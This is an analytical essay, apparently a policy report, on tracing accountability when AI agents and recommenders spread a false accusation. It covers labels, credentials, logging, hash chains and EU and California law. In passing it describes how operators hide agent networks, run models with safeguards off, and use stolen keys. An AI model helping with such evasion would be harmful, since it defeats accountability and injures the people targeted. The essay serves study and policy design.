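Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU's amendments postponed other parts of the AI Act but gave existing generative systems only four extra months to add marks. The law firm Cobalt says material in circulation before August needs no mark. Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

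California extended its law to small developers by dropping a threshold of one million monthly users, but it also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The platform rule in AB 2713 (text in CalMatters, 2026) addresses the failure that the Post found, but it covers only provenance data in widely adopted formats and bans stripping that data only where compliance is technically feasible.

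None of these rules would have put a mark on the accusation, because a human wrote it. They would apply to comments the operator's agents composed, at least in Europe. California's hidden disclosures don't have to cover text. But the duty to disclose would fall on the operator, who had taken steps to hide. The developer's duty would not help much either if the operator could switch off the marks after downloading the model. In California, a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosures must act within 72 hours, but it has no duty to look for licensees who have done so.

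California's law is also designed not to identify speakers. The data that platforms must let users inspect concern the device or AI system, and the definition in SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), excludes anything that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. This protects a whistleblower who posts a video anonymously, but it also means a platform could comply fully without telling the shopkeeper anything about who ran the 300 accounts.

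### Labels for automated accounts

To expose the operator, a mark would have to be on the accounts or the reposts, not on the resident's words. The simplest such mark is a label that identifies an account as automated. Twitter introduced one in 2022 that also names the person or organisation behind the account. It works well for a weather service or an earthquake alert, but the account's owner chooses whether to switch it on, and the operator would leave it off.

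The law can require disclosure, but it mostly affects people who would have disclosed willingly. Article 50 requires developers to design systems that talk to people in a way that lets users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A California law from 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote, so it doesn't cover a false accusation against a shopkeeper.

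Platforms could apply the labels themselves when an account behaves like a machine. But agents that write varied comments at plausible hours would often escape detection, and platforms would sometimes mislabel people who post very often or use scheduling or accessibility software. To remove the label, those people might have to prove who they are, which is a small nuisance for most but a serious danger for a dissident. The label could also mislead readers, as Hamilton 68's did, if they took "automated" to mean "foreign" or "false".

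### Identifiers for agents and for people

A stricter approach gives each agent an identifier that others can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, so that people dealing with an agent can find relevant information about it. The agent could sign its posts with a key linked to a registered operator, and the signature would be very hard to forge without stealing the key. If the shopkeeper's enemy had used registered agents, the platform could have seen immediately that one customer was behind all 300 accounts.

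He would not have registered them. An agent can use an ordinary account through an ordinary web browser, and he needs nobody's permission to run a model on his own computer. Identifiers for agents therefore constrain dishonest operators only if platforms restrict accounts without identifiers. To do that fairly, a platform has to know which of those accounts belong to humans.

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way to find out without asking for names, called the "personhood credential". A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single credential. They can prove to a website that they hold one without revealing who they are, and cryptography stops different websites from linking their activity. A platform that allowed one account per credential would force the operator to find 300 people. He could still pay people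 to lend him theirs, as operators already buy accounts, but this would cost more and leave more witnesses.

This protects anonymous speakers much better than a rule that everyone must post under a real name. But it gives the issuer power over who may speak, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. People without identity documents might also lose access. A group of 300 sincere neighbours would rightly pass the check, so it would limit the number of fake accounts without showing whether real ones were working together.

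### Signed reposts

Some networks already attach a signature when a user shares a post. On Bluesky, a repost is a small record that contains the address and hash of the original post, and it belongs to a collection of records signed with a key for the reposter's account. Anyone can therefore check which accounts reposted an item, and nobody can replace the original undetected. With 300 such records, an investigator could establish the order in which the operator's accounts reposted the item and look for other posts they had boosted together.

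A signature identifies an account, though, and the server that hosts the account usually holds the signing key. The signatures wouldn't show that one man controlled all 300 accounts. He could also avoid creating the records by telling his agents to paste the resident's words into new posts, as they did in the shopkeeper's town. Software can find identical text, but an agent can reword each copy in seconds. The recommender doesn't repost anything, so its part would appear only in the platform's internal records.

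Provenance marks put people who post under a pseudonym at risk because the record is permanent. A signed history of everything an account has spread makes it easier to work out who owns it from their interests, contacts and hours of activity. Anyone who learns the owner's name even once can link every earlier repost to that person. A teacher in an authoritarian country might accept the risk of being identified for one careful post but not for years of casual sharing.

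### Where an account is based

In November 2025 X began to show the country or region where each account is based. According to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*, X infers this from where the user often connects. The same panel shows when the account was created and how its owner downloaded the app. The notice doesn't depend on the account owner's honesty, as a voluntary label would. Users quickly noticed that several popular accounts posting about American politics appeared to be based abroad.

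The notice was sometimes wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that it placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. X's head of product promised accuracy of nearly 99.99 per cent after an upgrade, but even an accurate reading of a connection may not show where the user is, because a virtual private network (VPN) can route traffic through another country. TechRadar's *X could show if you're using a VPN* describes X's plan to warn readers when an account appears to use one. Such a warning is useful, but it makes ordinary people who want privacy look suspicious. Many Russians use VPNs simply because their government blocks social media. Euronews (2025) also quotes a warning that a cluster of accounts in one place may only show where a large VPN provider operates.

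A correct location also does not show who sponsors an account. Fortune found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states, and some people run political accounts from abroad to earn money from engagement. Blaming the country an account is run from would repeat the mistake that readers of Hamilton 68 made.

The notice can put critics of authoritarian governments at risk. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, X lets users in countries that punish speech show only their region, and exempts government accounts for security reasons. The regional option reduces the danger, but only if X recognises which countries are dangerous and users find the setting.

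If the shopkeeper's enemy were abroad and careless, the notice might show 300 supposed neighbours posting from another continent, and many readers would stop believing them. But if he lived two streets from the shop, the notice would correctly place them all in the shop's country, making them look more like neighbours.

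## What would have to be logged, and who could read the logs?

Logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity, could show who ran the 300 accounts and what the platform did after the shopkeeper complained. He could not have learned either from a mark on the resident's post. Platforms log a great deal for their own purposes, but outsiders seldom see these logs.

### Working backwards from the ladder

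Each time an AI system amplifies content, software could log some of the facts used to place a party on the responsibility ladder, such as the operator's instruction, the operator's link to the agents, and any complaint that had already reached someone who could act on it. Evidence of negligence or encouragement is harder to log because it is usually in test reports, budgets, emails and payment records.

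An absence of warnings also proves little if people had no way to give them. According to the Rohingya plaintiffs, Facebook's users in Myanmar could not report posts in Burmese, so Facebook could have had reason to worry even if it had received no complaints there.

### A record for each amplifying act

The table gives a minimal record, filled in for one repost by an agent and one time the recommender showed someone the accusation. The resident posted on Monday evening, the shopkeeper complained at noon on Tuesday, and the crowd attacked that night.

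| Field | An agent's repost | A display by the recommender | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and parent item | New post containing the resident's words; her post is the parent | The resident's post | Causation |
| Account | One of the 300 | None; the platform acted itself | Control |
| Agent and operator | Agent 112; the shopkeeper's enemy | The recommender; the platform | Control |
| Instruction | Repost the accusation word for word | The ranking weights in force that day | Knowledge and control |
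| Model version | A downloaded model with its safeguards off | That week's ranking model | Control |
| Time | Monday, 21:02 | Tuesday, 19:30 | Causation and knowledge |
| Ranking score and reason | None; the operator ordered it | 0.480, after a burst of reposts; 80 per cent chance of display | Causation |
| Exposures | 14 | One, to a user who lives near the shop | Causation |
| Warnings already received | None | The shopkeeper's complaint, which a moderator opened on Tuesday at 12:40 | Knowledge |

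The operator's instruction is enough to put him on the top step, provided that the log entry above it identifies him correctly. If he had given his agents a vaguer instruction, such as to make people angry about crime, the reason field would record why the agent chose this post.

For the platform, the important comparison is between when a moderator opened the complaint, at 12:40, and when the recommender was still showing the post, at 19:30. If the complaint was credible, the platform tolerated the post for almost seven hours. The record has to include who opened the complaint and when, because an automatic receipt doesn't show that any employee knew about it.

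Judging whether the accusation contributed to the attack on the shop requires a log of who saw it. If the attackers had accounts on the platform, the log could show whether and when each of them saw the accusation, and whether it came from the recommender, a fake account or a friend. It could not show that reading the post made them go, because someone who had already heard the rumour at work might have scrolled past the post without a thought.

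The chatbot's log would be slightly different, recording the user's question, the passages its search retrieved and its answer. Without the passages, the shopkeeper could only guess whether the company could have detected the thin sourcing.

No single party could fill in the whole table. The platform has the times, scores and exposures, but it can't see the instruction behind a repost or the model that carried it out. It can identify the parent item when the text is identical, but would have to infer it if the agents had reworded the accusation. The operator's name is often the most doubtful entry. An attribution may identify only the country where the operators worked, as Smith and colleagues point out, or it may identify the individuals and the authority they answered to. A usable record would therefore state the basis for each identification along with the name.

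### Estimating the spread under another ranking rule

The 80 per cent chance of display is in the table because of the baseline problem. The shopkeeper would like to know how far the accusation would have spread under a different rule, such as one that ignored reposts by very new accounts. If the recommender chooses partly at random and logs the probability of each choice, an analyst can estimate this from the log without running a new experiment. The method is called inverse propensity scoring, "propensity" being the probability of selection:

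estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [ r × (q ÷ p) ]

Here n is the number of logged visits and Σ means the sum over them. The result r is 1 if the viewer reposted the accusation and 0 if not. The logged probability that the recommender would show what it showed is p, and the probability that the new rule would have shown the same thing is q. A repost counts for less if the new rule would rarely have shown the post to that viewer.

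Suppose the accusation competed for the top place in 2,000 visits, half of them by people in the town.

| Visitors | Visits | p | Times shown | Reposts | q | Weight (q ÷ p) | Estimated reposts under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |
| People elsewhere | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 2 |

The new rule would have led to about 42 reposts (0.021 per visit) instead of 100. It would have cut displays of the accusation by 70 per cent, from 1,600 to 480, but reposts would have fallen by less because most of the lost displays would have gone to people elsewhere, who seldom reposted it. Assuming that reposts fall in proportion to displays would give 30, which is too low.

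The method becomes unreliable when the logged probability is close to zero. Suppose the neighbour who was with the shopkeeper that evening writes a post to clear him. The recommender gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the top place, and a chronological feed would give it a 1 in 2 chance, so the weight is 500. If one viewer in ten would repost it, 1,000 visits to a chronological feed would produce about 50 reposts. But the recommender's log of 1,000 visits would contain only about one display of the post. The method would estimate 0 reposts roughly nine times out of ten, and 500 or more otherwise. These estimates are correct on average, but that is little help to a court deciding a single case.

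*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) describes this instability as a common problem and compares the basic method with a version that divides by the sum of the weights. Analysts can also cap the weights, though *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) warns that this may introduce bias. In the neighbour's case, a cap of 10 would make the estimates much steadier but lower their average from 50 to 1.

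When a post's probability is zero, the log contains no information about the post's effect. A recommender that always puts the highest score first gives every post a probability of 0 or 1, so the platform has to add some randomness deliberately. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers added controlled randomness to the scores a search engine used to place advertisements. Netflix sets aside a small share of its traffic and chooses what to show those members at random from a known distribution, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). It logs the exact probability of each choice, so nobody has to estimate it later.

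Large platforms can't always do this across their whole system, because a post or an advertisement has to get through several stages of selection. In *Beyond IPS*, a paper from Meta, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) report that the probabilities are often unavailable for advertisements. They train a model to predict the results instead. Its predictions can be biased when the new rule would show very different things from those in the log, so they also propose a test for when to run a live experiment instead of relying on the log.

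Showing posts at random also raises an ethical problem, because the platform will sometimes promote a false accusation only to collect measurements. It could exclude posts that someone has reported, but it would then learn less about those posts.

Even with perfect probabilities, the example understates the new rule's effect because it treats each visit separately. With 58 fewer reposts, fewer people would have the accusation among their candidates an hour later. An analyst could use the parent items to follow chains of reposts and simulate the rest, but this would give her a model of the spread rather than a measurement.

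### Making changes to a log visible

A platform that keeps such a log is creating evidence that could be used against it, so the shopkeeper would have reason to wonder whether anyone had edited the log. Smith and colleagues expect organisations tied to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge attributions in court more often, so investigators will also need records that can withstand scrutiny from opposing lawyers.

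A hash chain makes editing detectable. It uses the same kind of hash as content credentials do. Each entry's hash covers the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3, hash of entry 2)

If somebody at the platform changes the logged time of the shopkeeper's complaint from noon to midnight, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the hash included in the next entry. The platform could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so it also has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, at regular intervals. The outsider learns nothing about the entries from the hash. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing such hashes among the classified advertisements in the New York Times, where nobody could change them afterwards.

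A chain protects only what the platform logged. If the platform's software never logged the complaint, the chain would be intact despite the missing complaint. One remedy is for the platform to give everyone who complains a signed receipt, which the shopkeeper could then compare with the log.

Deleting an entry breaks the chain too, even when the platform does it to protect someone's privacy. Engineers can avoid this by storing personal data separately and adding only a hash of the data combined with a random number to the chain. The platform can then erase the data and the number later without breaking the chain.

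### A complete record in a simulation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social platform that logs almost everything an investigator would want. Language-model agents play ordinary users, called civilians, and operators, who run a campaign from public accounts. A hidden manager sends the operators private guidance. When an operator publishes a message, the system logs who proposed it, whether the platform's rules allowed it, which civilians saw it, how another language model judged its content, and whether any civilian's beliefs changed. A researcher can trace a change in the whole population back to individual posts.

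The simulation also has a real baseline, because the researchers ran the same population with and without the operators and the manager, then subtracted one result from the other. They did this 13 times for each of two campaigns, with 10,000 civilians in every run and 1,000 operators in the runs that included them. In one campaign, trust in public institutions fell 0.336 points further on a ten-point scale when the operators were present. The other campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. The software also handled a separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

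Someone who had only the exposure counts would have missed most of the difference between the campaigns, because similar numbers of exposures had very different effects. The campaign about institutions produced about 597,000 exposures that entered the measurement, and 90 per cent of them changed a civilian's score. The two topics in the other campaign produced about 495,000 each, and only 29 and 34 per cent of those changed a score.

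No real log could include the belief scores, however. The researchers know how much each exposure changed a civilian's belief because they wrote the rule that calculates it, which multiplies the message's judged persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in its source, a discount for repetition and several other factors. Olejnik and colleagues say that the results do not estimate real persuasion and may depend on the language model. The simulated civilians also passed on little of the material, whereas in the shopkeeper's town sincere reposts accounted for much of the spread. The simulation is best read as a list of what a full investigation would need, including a second run of the town without the operator, which is impossible outside a simulation.

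### What AI companies can infer from their own accounts

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see the instructions behind an operation, the account that sent them and the model version, none of which a platform can see. Anthropic used a shared technical identifier to trace the fake news sites of the French agency LKM to a single account.

But the company can see little of an operation after the content is published. In one Russian state-media case, Anthropic searched for published copies of what Claude had written and found results ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. It could not tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through Claude or confirm which customers had paid LKM.

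Some of the evidence predates the company's log. In an operation that served a radio station in the Central African Republic, the templates and standing instructions suggested to Anthropic that the operators had done most of their planning before sending any prompts. Anthropic found the operation only after a tip from outside investigators.

The account in the log may not belong to the operator either. Operators hid their identities using VPNs, foreign phone numbers and resellers. In one criminal case, intruders used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks, and a careless reader of the log would have blamed the customer for the intruders' actions.

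OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's evidence about the campaign therefore came largely from the user's own account, and staff have reasons to exaggerate when they report to their superiors. OpenAI did find activity online that matched some of the tactics.

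The reports also mentioned models that the operators ran on their own machines. The shopkeeper's enemy did the same, so no company has a log of his instructions. The only record may be on his own computer, where he can delete it, and a hash chain does not help if he controls every copy. Police might recover the record, but they would have to identify him first, probably through the platform's records of how he opened and used the accounts.

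The platform's records would be needed even if he had used a hosted model, because a log of what a model wrote gives very little evidence of how far any of it spread. OpenAI found that some posts from a single batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none.

### What the Digital Services Act opens

Outsiders have lost much of their access to platform data. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act restores some access, but only to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so Article 40 now covers one chatbot as well.

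Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples that match much of the table above, including what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations and the results of platforms' own experiments. A platform can't refuse just because the data are commercially sensitive. But Article 40 only gives access to records a platform has kept, and doesn't require it to keep the ones an investigator would want. If a platform answers that the data don't exist, the national regulator examines whether that is true.

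The regulation took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants need a data protection assessment and certified security standards, and must apply separately for each platform.

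Access to public data is further along but has large gaps. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* how they and their colleagues recorded everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to a set of test accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49 per cent of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

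The tools also removed most of the data that came with each post. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of 186 fields, and the missing ones tended to concern the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had labelled a post or ranked it lower. A researcher who studied the shopkeeper's case with these tools might not find the resident's post, since only a few friends followed the resident. If the researcher did find it, she could count the likes but not see how the platform had treated the post.

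The Commission has enforced this part of the law once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although a board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate". X is contesting the fine in court, and the United States will support X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

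Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. The Commission can demand data to check whether a platform is complying, and can order it to preserve records. It ordered TikTok to do so on 5 December 2024, the day before Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, so that evidence about the campaign would not be lost while officials decided what to investigate.

The shopkeeper can't use Article 40 himself. He would have to persuade a court to order disclosure, and American courts usually want some evidence that a claim has merit before they let a plaintiff unmask an anonymous account.

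### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must design such a system to record events automatically, and both the developer and the operator must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, policing and border control. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final law does not include them.

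The list does cover AI systems intended to influence how people vote, with an exception for back-office campaign tools. A network of agents that promotes a candidate could qualify. The shopkeeper's enemy wanted to stir up anger about a robbery, so his network probably would not, and he would have been unlikely to obey the rule anyway. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

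The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require companies to keep logs, but withholding evidence can count against them in court. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the case is so technically complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving it and has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

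These rules would suit a dispute about a recommender or a chatbot well, but most of the shopkeeper's losses fall outside the directive. He could rely on it only if he had been hurt in the fire or had lost private belongings. The words "at its disposal" leave another gap, because a manufacturer that never recorded the ranking scores, or deleted them in the ordinary course of business, could argue that it has withheld nothing.

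### Privacy, cost and time

The log of exposures does more to establish causation than any other field, but it is also the most intrusive because it is a history of what everybody read. After the fire, police might reasonably ask which of the attackers had seen the accusation, but they could as easily ask for the name of everyone in town who had seen it, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong. A government could make the same request to find the readers of an article about a protest.

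A 2006 EU directive made telephone and internet companies store data about everybody's communications for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 because it interfered with the privacy of practically the whole population without adequate limits. A law that made platforms keep years of records on what every user was shown would face the same objection.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar view of recommenders. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that collecting less personal data may itself reduce systemic risks. While a user has chosen a feed without profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile them. It could presumably still record that it had shown a post if it used the entry only for accountability, but it would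 be strongly tempted to use the entry for other purposes.

A large platform could probably afford to store the logs. If 100 million daily users each see 300 posts, and each showing takes 100 bytes to record, the platform would log 3 terabytes a day, or about 550 terabytes over six months. Storing that much would cost around $11,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Also recording the posts that the recommender considered and rejected would cost about fifty times as much, assuming 1,500 candidates for every 30 posts shown, though the platform could record the candidates for a random 1 per cent of visits. These are rough figures for a very large company, and a volunteer who runs a local forum would find even the software a burden.

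Responding to data requests costs more than storing the data because it requires lawyers and engineers. Meta, TikTok and X are all challenging data demands from Ofcom, the British regulator. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the demands the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Companies have an interest in calling requests burdensome, but a regulator may also learn more by requesting the right fields than by requesting everything.

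How long to keep a log entry depends on what it records. California and England generally allow a year to sue for defamation, so the six months in the AI Act would be too short for a claimant who was slow to get legal advice. Instructions, model versions and ranking weights reveal little about readers, so a company could keep them for years. Records of who saw each post could be deleted after a few weeks unless somebody complained about the post, in which case the platform would freeze the entries for that post alone. The shopkeeper complained within a day, so this would have preserved what he needed. It would not help someone who learned of an accusation only months later. People could also abuse it by reporting a post to preserve a list of its readers, so the platform should keep the frozen entries sealed until a court asks for them.

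### When the log is missing

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy sued a goldsmith in an English court. The boy had found a jewel and taken it to the goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not give them back, so nobody could value them. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Courts still draw such inferences against people who withhold or destroy evidence.

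American federal courts are now more cautious about penalising the loss of electronic records. They first ask whether a party should have preserved the data because it expected a lawsuit, and whether it took reasonable steps to do so. They let a jury presume that the lost data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A platform that deleted its logs on a fixed schedule before anyone had complained would face little risk of a penalty.

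There is a good argument for going further when a company never kept the log. A platform that records its warnings gives the shopkeeper proof of what it knew. If missing records carry no penalty, that platform would have been better off recording nothing and saying that it never knew. The platform is also the only party that could have kept the record, and for a large one the cost is modest.

But a general presumption against anyone without logs would push every service to record as much as possible about its users. It would make a messaging service look guilty for collecting little data to protect privacy. It could also ruin a volunteer who runs a local forum and did not know that such records might matter.

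A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The inference could apply only to large services, to fields that a law or the company's own policy required it to keep, and to the fact that the missing entry would have settled. Suppose the platform couldn't produce its log for Tuesday afternoon, although the shopkeeper had a receipt for his complaint. A court could presume that an employee had read the complaint and that the recommender had kept promoting the post. The platform could rebut this with a backup or a moderator's testimony. The court should not presume that the attackers had read the accusation on the platform, because a complaint log would never have shown that.

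If the operator wiped his computer after hearing about the fire, a court could reasonably hold that against him once someone found him. The developer of his model also has no record of the reposts, but the missing record is not evidence against the developer, because the model ran on a machine the developer could not see.
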